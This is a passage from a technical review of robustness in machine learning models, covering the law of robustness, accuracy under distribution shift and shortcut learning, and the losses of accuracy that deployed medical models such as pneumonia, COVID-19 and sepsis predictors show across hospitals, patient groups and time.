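Peter shows that the original rate of $\sqrt{nd/p}$ still holds under several weaker assumptions if the sample size meets extra conditions. The inputs may have heavier tails than a bell curve, or may come from a random process in which each input depends on the last. For a mixture of distributions, the average of their constants can replace the worst one.

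Other work changes the loss. Bubeck and Sellke sketch a version for general smooth losses, and Das, Batra and Srivastava prove one for Bregman divergences in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (2024). Bregman divergences include squared error and common classification losses, and for all of them the best prediction is the average label given the input. The theorem also covers models with $K$ outputs, but the bound shrinks by a factor of $K$. Peter reduces this factor to $\sqrt K$, which is about 32 instead of 1,000 for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

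The original conjecture placed no limit on the weights of a two-layer network, so the universal law did not settle it. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves it, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU networks and others with piecewise-linear activations. Each neuron in such a network adds a crease to an otherwise linear function. If the function's slope never exceeds $L$, the slope can change by at most $2L$ at a crease, so a smooth function has only mild creases, however large the weights that produce them. This lets Shmalo count functions instead of weights. The argument does not carry over to smooth activations, for which most of the conjecture remains open.

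Compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the law either. Bubeck and Sellke's bound for a compressed network with $s$ nonzero parameters depends on $s$ and only logarithmically on the size of the original network.

### Width and capacity in experiments

Larger networks are more robust in experiments, consistent with the law, but the gains vary a lot. On MNIST, robust accuracy jumped once the network passed a certain size. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-70-16 has some 267 million parameters, about seven times as many as a 28-10, which lowers $\sqrt{nd/p}$ by a factor of 2.7. Among the 2020 leaderboard entries trained with extra photographs, the larger network raised robust accuracy by only 3.1 points.

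This is probably because these networks, like the one Yang and colleagues trained adversarially, already fitted their training images robustly and failed mainly on new ones. The law concerns the fit to the training data, which capacity did not limit.

More data can make a network more robust even though the bound rises with $n$. For a 70-16 network, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 0.8 with the 50,000 original images and about 24 with 50 million generated ones, yet the 2023 network trained on 50 million images was far more robust than the same design trained without them. This is consistent with the law, which applies only to models that fit below the noise level. A network trained on 50 million images probably memorizes little of the noise in their labels, so it doesn't need the steep slopes that memorizing the noise would require. For the same reason, Bubeck and Sellke suggest that stopping training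 before the model fits the noise could avoid the need for a larger one, and they cite supporting experiments on adversarial training.

Von Berg and colleagues tested the effect of width without adversarial training. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units, as well as convolutional networks, until each classified at least 99 per cent of its training images correctly. They attacked every image with increasingly large changes and recorded the size that first altered the prediction. The average distance to the decision boundary increased with width and then levelled off, so the narrow networks were more sensitive even though all the networks fitted the training data almost equally well. But the measured distances are upper estimates, as with any attack, and the fully connected networks were only about 50 per cent accurate on new CIFAR-10 images.

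### Smoothness as the scarce resource

Bubeck and Sellke's law resembles the allocation model in some ways, though they do not mention highly optimized tolerance. The parameters act as the fixed resource. A model with about $n$ parameters can fit the training labels but has none left to make the fit smooth, so it is sensitive to small changes in its input. The forester has a similar problem, since empty sites that stop common fires cannot also stop rare ones. In both cases, more of the resource reduces the fragility. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, no classifier of any size is both robust and accurate.

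The bound on sensitivity is proportional to $\kappa$, so it also rises with the degree of tuning. With coin-flip labels, lowering the training error from 1 to 0.9 gives $\kappa = 0.1$, and lowering it to 0 gives $\kappa = 1$, which makes the bound ten times higher. A model that learns only the true relation has a $\kappa$ of about zero, so the bound does not constrain it. On this reading, fragility comes from fitting noise in the training labels, which does not improve predictions on new data.

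The comparison is weaker on where the fragility lies. In the forest, a new pattern of sparks hits the patches that the design left unprotected. A model's steep slopes may also be where inputs are rare, but the law does not specify their location or whether a shift in the data would move inputs there.

The experiments by von Berg and colleagues partly support the idea that capacity is scarce. The distance to the boundary grew with width but then plateaued, and it should have kept growing if a shortage of parameters were the only cause of sensitivity. They attribute the plateau to the best classifier that such networks can represent, whose distance to the boundary is also finite. A limit in the training method could produce the same plateau, since a training loss close to zero no longer drives gradient descent to use spare parameters for smoothness.

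## Whether accuracy on familiar data carries over to new data

Fog filters and adversarial changes are deliberate alterations, but models in use more often receive naturally shifted data, such as data from another hospital or a later year. If training produces optimized fragility, tuning a model more and more closely to its training distribution should eventually lower its shifted accuracy, the share of correct answers on the new data.

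### A shared cost or crossing curves

Suppose researchers test many models on familiar data and then on data from a new source. Every model may lose accuracy while the ranking stays the same, as when a whole class takes a harder exam. Alternatively, the models that did best on the familiar data may fall behind less closely tuned ones, so that the curves cross, as HOT predicts.

In the allocation model, a small shift in event frequencies makes the fully tuned allocation worse than the halfway one. The hazards again have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, but a share $q$ of events follows the reversed frequencies. The fully tuned allocation has an expected loss of $1.82 + 10.74q$, and the halfway allocation $2.06 + 3.49q$. These are equal at $q \approx 0.033$, so the last stage of tuning does harm once more than about one event in thirty follows the reversed frequencies. The final adjustments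 hardly lower the loss under the planned frequencies because that loss is flat at its minimum. The loss under other frequencies usually still has a slope there, so the same adjustments can raise it more.

### Rebuilding the test sets

In the best-known test of this kind, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. They then tested models published over a decade on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

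The last column of the table gives the drop on the probit scale. This scale converts each accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop, probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 0.45 |
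| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.36 |

All the models were less accurate on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.69 extra points on the new one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76). On ImageNet the figure was 1.11 (1.07 to 1.19). On the probit scale, the drop was nearly the same for weak and strong models.

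Recht and colleagues show how a constant drop could arise. Give each image a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each model a skill $s$. If a model with skill $s$ classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Raising $\mu$ while holding $\sigma$ fixed lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount on the probit scale. This is meant as an illustration, not a claim about the true mechanism.

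The new images seem harder for models. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when the researchers kept only the ImageNet candidates that crowd workers had selected most often for their class, but 11.8 points lower when they matched the original selection frequencies. All the images in both new sets had correct labels. In a limited check on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old images and on the new ones that were hardest for models.

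The experiment also tested whether years of choosing models by their scores on the same test images had over-tuned later models to the quirks of those images. If so, the later models' gains should have shrunk on new images, but the gains grew. Recht and colleagues cannot rule out that reusing the test images inflated all models' scores by roughly the same amount.

### One line for thousands of models

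Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and to many more kinds of shift. They plotted shifted accuracy against standard accuracy on probit scales and fitted straight lines. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

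| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.1) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs with the same ten labels | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
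| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite and wildlife data come from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks built from shifts that occur in applications.

Miller and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks after every pass through the training data, changed the models' size and regularization, and trained on between 1 and 80 per cent of the images. All the models stayed on the same line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. In these experiments, longer training raised both accuracies, and stopping early gave no protection against the shift.

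They prove a linear relationship for a simple case in which two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds in $d$ dimensions, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the probit-transformed accuracies on the original and shifted data lie close to a straight line, and the deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 3,072 dimensions and a move about as large as the noise in one feature, the deviation is at most about 0.05, with 95 per cent probability. The deviation is small because a random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the directions that a classifier relies on. An attacker who knows the classifiers can choose a direction for which the accuracies no longer follow the line, and models with equal standard accuracy may then differ widely in accuracy on the shifted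 data.

In the designed forest, even untargeted sparks land mostly in the large patches. Natural shift would cause the same trouble for a tuned model only if it moved inputs towards the places where the model is weak.

### Effective robustness

A line makes it possible to separate two reasons for high shifted accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a model's accuracy beyond what the line predicts its effective robustness:

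$$\text{effective robustness} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary models. With the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet, a model with 80 per cent standard accuracy should score about 68.6 per cent on the rebuilt test set. If it scores 72 per cent, its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Techniques designed to make models robust gave little or no effective robustness on most natural shifts. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and for adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. Adversarial training did help with small changes between neighbouring video frames, giving networks an average effective robustness of 6.7 points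 on one video dataset. But their standard accuracy was so much lower that the ResNet-50 versions still scored 8.5 points below ordinary ones on the shifted frames.

This is unfavourable to HOT, because the less tuned networks had a smaller drop but were still less accurate afterwards.

Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23. Removing up to 31 of every 32 ImageNet training images lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so quantity alone did not cause the gains.

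### Broad image–text data

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions, has much more effective robustness than these models. It can classify images without further training by comparing each image with a written description of every class. *Interpreting CLIP* reviews evidence against the idea that the captions explain this robustness by teaching the model what an object is, apart from how it usually looks. That evidence includes a model with no language supervision that matched CLIP's effective robustness.

 

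The review in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) instead credits work that traces the robustness to the variety of CLIP's training data.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that changing the size of the training set without changing its mix of images left effective robustness the same, which rules out size as the source of CLIP's robustness. According to *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), models pretrained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, also have effective robustness compared with models trained on ImageNet. The same paper adds that training on a target distribution can raise accuracy there but reduce robustness to shift.

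This warning partly fits optimized fragility. Miller and colleagues cite research in which pretrained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during fine-tuning for a task. However, a model can lose effective robustness even as its accuracy on shifted data rises, if the rise is smaller than the line predicts. The curves cross only when accuracy on shifted data falls.

The benefit of varied data also fits HOT, since a forester who knows about more kinds of spark can plan for them. But part of that benefit may not be robustness. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2025) points out that web-scale datasets cover so many styles of image that they may already include the styles that the tests treat as unfamiliar.

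Varied training data seems to matter in medicine too. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) compares models for microscope images of tissue, the largest with more than 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Size was only weakly correlated with robustness to altered pixels and stains (coefficients of 0.15 to 0.55). The paper concludes that architecture and the diversity of the pretraining data matter more than size.

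### Where the curves cross

Camelyon17, one of the WILDS benchmarks, shows no linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. It contains patches of breast tissue from several hospitals, and a model must detect tumours in patches from a hospital that supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 per cent accuracy on data from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is equivalent to guessing, to 95 per cent at the new hospital.

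Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at these data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks for one to ten passes, with ten random seeds. Within almost every network, versions with higher standard accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy, though standard accuracy varied little. The researchers then trained more last layers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These covered a wider range of standard accuracy, and as it increased, shifted accuracy first rose and then fell.

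A small example shows how both patterns can come from one cause. A model estimates a number $y$ from two measurements with independent errors. The first has error variance 1 everywhere. The second has error variance 0.25 in the training data and more elsewhere. If the model puts weight $w$ on the second and $1-w$ on the first, its average squared error is $(1-w)^2 + w^2v$, where $v$ is the second measurement's error variance.

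| Weight $w$ | Familiar data ($v = 0.25$) | Moderate shift ($v = 1$) | Large shift ($v = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.60 |

Training on familiar data moves the weight towards 0.8. Until the weight reaches 0.5, the errors on familiar data and under the moderate shift fall together, so a researcher who compared only models in this range would see no tradeoff. Beyond 0.5, training towards 0.8 still lowers the error on familiar data but raises it under the shift. The turning point is at $w = 1/(1+v)$, so it comes at a lower weight when the shift is larger. Teney and colleagues prove a related result for linear regression, in which adding an unreliable feature lowers the error on familiar data but raises it after a large enough shift.

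Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these downward trends, in which accuracy on shifted data falls as accuracy on familiar data rises, because of how they chose models. The trends disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), a large study of fine-tuned models, found that, of the measures taken on familiar data, error was the best single predictor of error on shifted data, and advised practitioners to concentrate on it. Teney and colleagues reply that this advice discards any model whose accuracy on shifted data comes at the expense of accuracy on familiar data.

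Higher standard accuracy also went with lower shifted accuracy, to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets. One is a set of research preprints from Wild-Time, a benchmark of shifts over time. In another, Waterbirds, the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. On both, choosing the training pass with the best standard accuracy gave worse shifted accuracy than choosing by shifted accuracy. The loss isn't fixed, though, since methods that use extra knowledge about the Camelyon17 task exceeded the best standard and shifted accuracies reached in these experiments.

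### Memorized errors in the labels

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found another way to reverse the trend. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label, and corrupted the labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher standard accuracy was correlated with lower shifted accuracy. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when early stopping, stronger regularization or a narrower network kept the model from memorizing the wrong labels.

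To memorize a wrong label, a network has to use details of the image that have nothing to do with the right answer. Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,000 irrelevant features, and a shift moves each feature by 0.2 on average against the classifier's answer, with a standard deviation of 1. The shift lowers the score by 2 on average. If correct answers had a margin of at most 1, Sanyal and colleagues' theorem guarantees that more than 99 per cent of those answers become wrong. With 100 such features, the score falls by only 0.2 on average.

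In their linear experiments, a larger training set raised standard accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy when some labels were wrong, because the model also had more errors to memorize. This is close to optimized fragility, and it agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's law, in which steep slopes come from fitting noise. But the satellite-image experiment used far more label noise than a carefully made dataset would contain, and the theorem applies only to shifts that push against the classifier on average. The random shift that Miller and colleagues analyse barely does this.

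### Benchmarks that cannot show a crossing

If higher accuracy on familiar data comes with lower accuracy on new data only when a clue models rely on becomes misleading, then a benchmark without such clues will always show the two accuracies rising together, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most leading benchmarks lack such clues. It derives the conditions under which a shift in the data reveals a model's reliance on shortcut features, and proves that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets audited in the paper still showed the pattern.

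*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully tuned empirical risk minimization matched the best specialized methods across seven datasets. But on *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark that deliberately changes which backgrounds go with which labels, it was the worst method tested, averaging 7.3 points below the best. *Spawrious* also notes that the satellite images in WILDS test a model on later years without reversing the clues in its training data. The close linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data for those images is therefore little evidence about shortcuts.

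Accuracy on new data can also rise with accuracy on familiar data overall but fall on some subsets of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the shifted test sets of widely used benchmarks for images on which models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse. They found coherent subsets, some with more than half of the test images. The remaining images must favour the better models strongly enough to produce the overall trend. A search for such images can pick up chance patterns, so the result is most convincing where the images in a subset visibly have something in common.

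Methods that estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels fail in the same circumstances. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that they failed on datasets whose groups contain strong misleading correlations, but not when the researchers grouped images by category alone.

### A test with graded shifts

Under most natural shifts that researchers have measured, models lose accuracy, but those that do better on familiar data still tend to do better on new data. This order sometimes reverses. In the clearest cases, it reversed because a clue the model relied on became misleading or because the model had memorized wrong labels. Neither cause requires a scarce resource, so these cases support the claim that tuning can cause fragility more than they support the allocation model.

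The existing lines may also cover only the rising part of a curve. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) hints at this for a different ability, detecting unfamiliar inputs. Across 56 models, detection improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 76 per cent, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, and declined at higher accuracies. The paper attributes the decline to training techniques that raise accuracy but also compress the network's internal features, so higher accuracy itself may not be the cause.

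A better test would follow single networks from the start of training until they fit their data completely, and measure their accuracy on shifts of increasing size. Under optimized fragility, shifted accuracy should peak and then fall, and the peak should come earlier for larger shifts. If shifts only lower accuracy for all networks alike, there should be no peak at any size. The test would need to cover clean and noisy labels, as well as shifts that change what a clue means and shifts that only make the inputs harder. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change what clues mean in real data.

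## Deployed models that lost accuracy across sites, populations and time

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how models perform outside their training data, because researchers can test a model on another hospital's patients or compare its predictions with later diagnoses. They have found losses of accuracy at new sites, in some patient groups and over time. Tuning explains only some of these losses.

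### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that identified hospitals by a metal marker. The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. They trained a convolutional network with about 7 million parameters on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested it on other patients. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

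| Training hospitals | New patients, same hospitals | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | – | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | – | 0.815 |

The AUC was lower in all five outside tests, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The other two, both in Indiana, are weak evidence that accuracy held, because only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the NIH-trained network's AUC there had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.644 to 0.807.

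The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 largely because the test set mixed patients from the two. On Mount Sinai patients alone it scored 0.805, and on NIH patients alone 0.733, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of NIH ones, so about 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the other X-rays came from NIH. A model that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone has an AUC equal to the average of these two shares, about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model.

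A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right on 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images. The metal marker that technicians use to show left or right was a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without it. Across 100 NIH images, an average of 73 per cent of the regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

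The same flaw can affect a model built for a single hospital. Another network identified without error whether a scan came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The wards used scanners from a different manufacturer than the emergency department did, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent of scans against 32.8 per cent).

To test whether networks exploit such clues, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of cases from each hospital differed.

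| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the AUC at the training hospitals and the lower the AUC in Indiana. The ranking of the networks therefore reversed, as optimized fragility predicts. The networks lost accuracy because the hospital stopped being a useful clue, as in the earlier example of a model with two measurements, and not because they lacked capacity. Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the differences between the scores there are uncertain.

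### Shortcuts in COVID-19 data

In 2020 many teams trained models to detect COVID-19 using X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. This accidentally let the models use any difference between the collections to predict the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images were 408 X-rays from an online repository, many of them cropped from scientific papers, and their negative images came from the 112,120 X-rays released by NIH. The networks did well on new images from these two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where positive and negative images came from the same region, also did well on images from that region and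 poorly on images from elsewhere.

To find the clues that the networks used, the researchers then swapped the left–right markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one. The swap divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

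The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This restriction addresses the possibility that the task itself had changed. Images chosen for publication probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient's X-ray can look normal.

Some of the performance that carried over to the new hospitals also came from features other than signs of disease. Networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam there, and either may be related to the diagnosis at both sites. A model can therefore pass a test at another hospital while still using a shortcut.

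*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to check data for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Each detector is trained to detect one shortcut, such as a difference in image sharpness or contrast between positive and negative cases. The detectors found both differences in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Even a carefully curated collection can become part of a misleading dataset, as when DeGrave and colleagues paired Spanish COVID-19 images from BIMCV, one of the three, with negative images from a different collection.

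### A sepsis alert used in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model is a penalized logistic regression, which weights facts about the patient and limits the size of the weights. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

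Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,000 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model issued alerts for nearly one patient in five, but only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. It missed about two thirds of all patients with sepsis.

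Much of this gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which differ between hospitals, and set its onset as the time when clinicians acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and did not credit the model for alerts that came after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The model was probably never as accurate as Epic's figures suggested at warning of sepsis that doctors had not yet recognized, so it cannot have lost that accuracy by moving to Michigan.

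The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. In a later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This is perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

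Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems already using it. To compare the systems, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

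| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | Share of alerted patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version roughly matched or exceeded those figures at all four systems. This is one of the better-documented cases in which accuracy held up outside the developer's tests. But every system had first adjusted the model to its own patients, so the study did not measure how an unadjusted copy would perform. The thresholds differ so much that a hospital using another's threshold would catch far more or far fewer cases than it intended.

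Two features of the study may also have made the model look more accurate than it is. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 9.8 to 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the system. Staff also saw the alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotic orders that count towards the study's definition of sepsis.

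The result also depends on the unit of evaluation. The AUCs in the table treat each hospital stay as one case, so an alert at any time before sepsis begins counts as a success. When Wong and colleagues instead tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one such case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) criticizes the common practice of evaluating these models only by patient.

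*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) evaluated a model that a health system in the northeastern United States had trained on its own data. Even with the same model and patients, the model's ability to separate patients with and without sepsis, the precision of its alerts and how early it gave warning all varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

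### Skin tone, age and sex

A model can keep its average accuracy and still fail particular groups of patients. Training sets for skin-lesion classifiers contain few images of darker skin, and the classifiers perform worse when tested on more varied images. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), which pools many studies, reports that AUC is 0.07 lower for darker skin than for lighter skin. It also reports the highest AUCs in specialist clinics and the lowest with smartphone images.

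*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reviews two earlier tests. In a 2019 competition, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy, which weights every diagnosis equally, fell from 82.0 per cent on familiar images to 58.8 per cent on a set designed to reflect the variety of clinical practice. Diagnoses absent from the training data were especially difficult. In the other test, Daneshjou and colleagues used varied clinical photographs with diagnoses confirmed by pathologists. The classifiers did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and further training on suitable images reduced the gap.

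These failures are concentrated where training data are sparse, which is only weak evidence for the allocation model. Further training helped, which suggests that the scarce resource was data, which researchers can collect, rather than the model's capacity. The size of the gap remains uncertain. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) notes that the main dataset built for varied skin tones is small, and that the Fitzpatrick scale was not designed to sort skin tones, although researchers use it that way.

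Correcting a bias at one hospital may not correct it at the next. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston, training each network to detect one of three conditions or the absence of any finding. They compared ordinary training with five other methods, several of which aim to stop a network from using a patient's race, sex or age as a shortcut. They then tested the networks on five other collections, three from the United States and one each from Spain and Vietnam.

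The study measured fairness by comparing groups of patients on the rate of errors that would delay treatment, either missing a disease or declaring a sick patient healthy. For an enlarged heart, the error rate of ordinary networks differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. Networks whose internal features revealed more about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps. Methods that remove this information nearly closed the gap in Boston with little loss of AUC.

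Overall performance at the other sites closely tracked performance in Boston, but fairness often did not. In five of the 16 combinations of condition and patient group examined, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. One reason appeared in a network trained in California, which was equally likely to declare sick men and sick women healthy there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

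Across 42 combinations of site, condition and group, choosing the network whose features revealed the least about patients' groups gave smaller fairness gaps at the new sites than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. This resembles over-tuning, because the network that best fit one hospital's data had a small gap there but still encoded the information that caused gaps elsewhere.

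For X-rays without any finding, networks with more equal error rates across groups had larger differences in calibration between groups, even on data from the same source as their training data. Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. This tradeoff arises because, except in special cases, no risk score can have both equal error rates and equal calibration if a disease is more common in one group than in another. That constraint is separate from the conservation of fragility, although the two tradeoffs look similar.

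Larger models trained on images and text haven't solved the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested one such model on five public chest X-ray datasets from several countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and the gaps between groups were larger than the gaps in board-certified radiologists' diagnoses.

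### Accuracy over time

A model that stays at one site can still become outdated as conditions change. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022) tests four kinds of model on 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, measuring each model's error relative to its error just after training. The models deteriorated in 91 per cent of the 128 model–dataset combinations. Some errors grew gradually and occasionally shrank again, some stayed low and then rose suddenly, and some became increasingly unpredictable.

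Some models performed well on drifting data, while others failed suddenly on data that grew slowly and predictably. The loss of accuracy must therefore depend partly on the model, not only on changes in the data. This is compatible with optimized fragility, but a model that cannot follow a trend would also lose accuracy, even without over-tuning.

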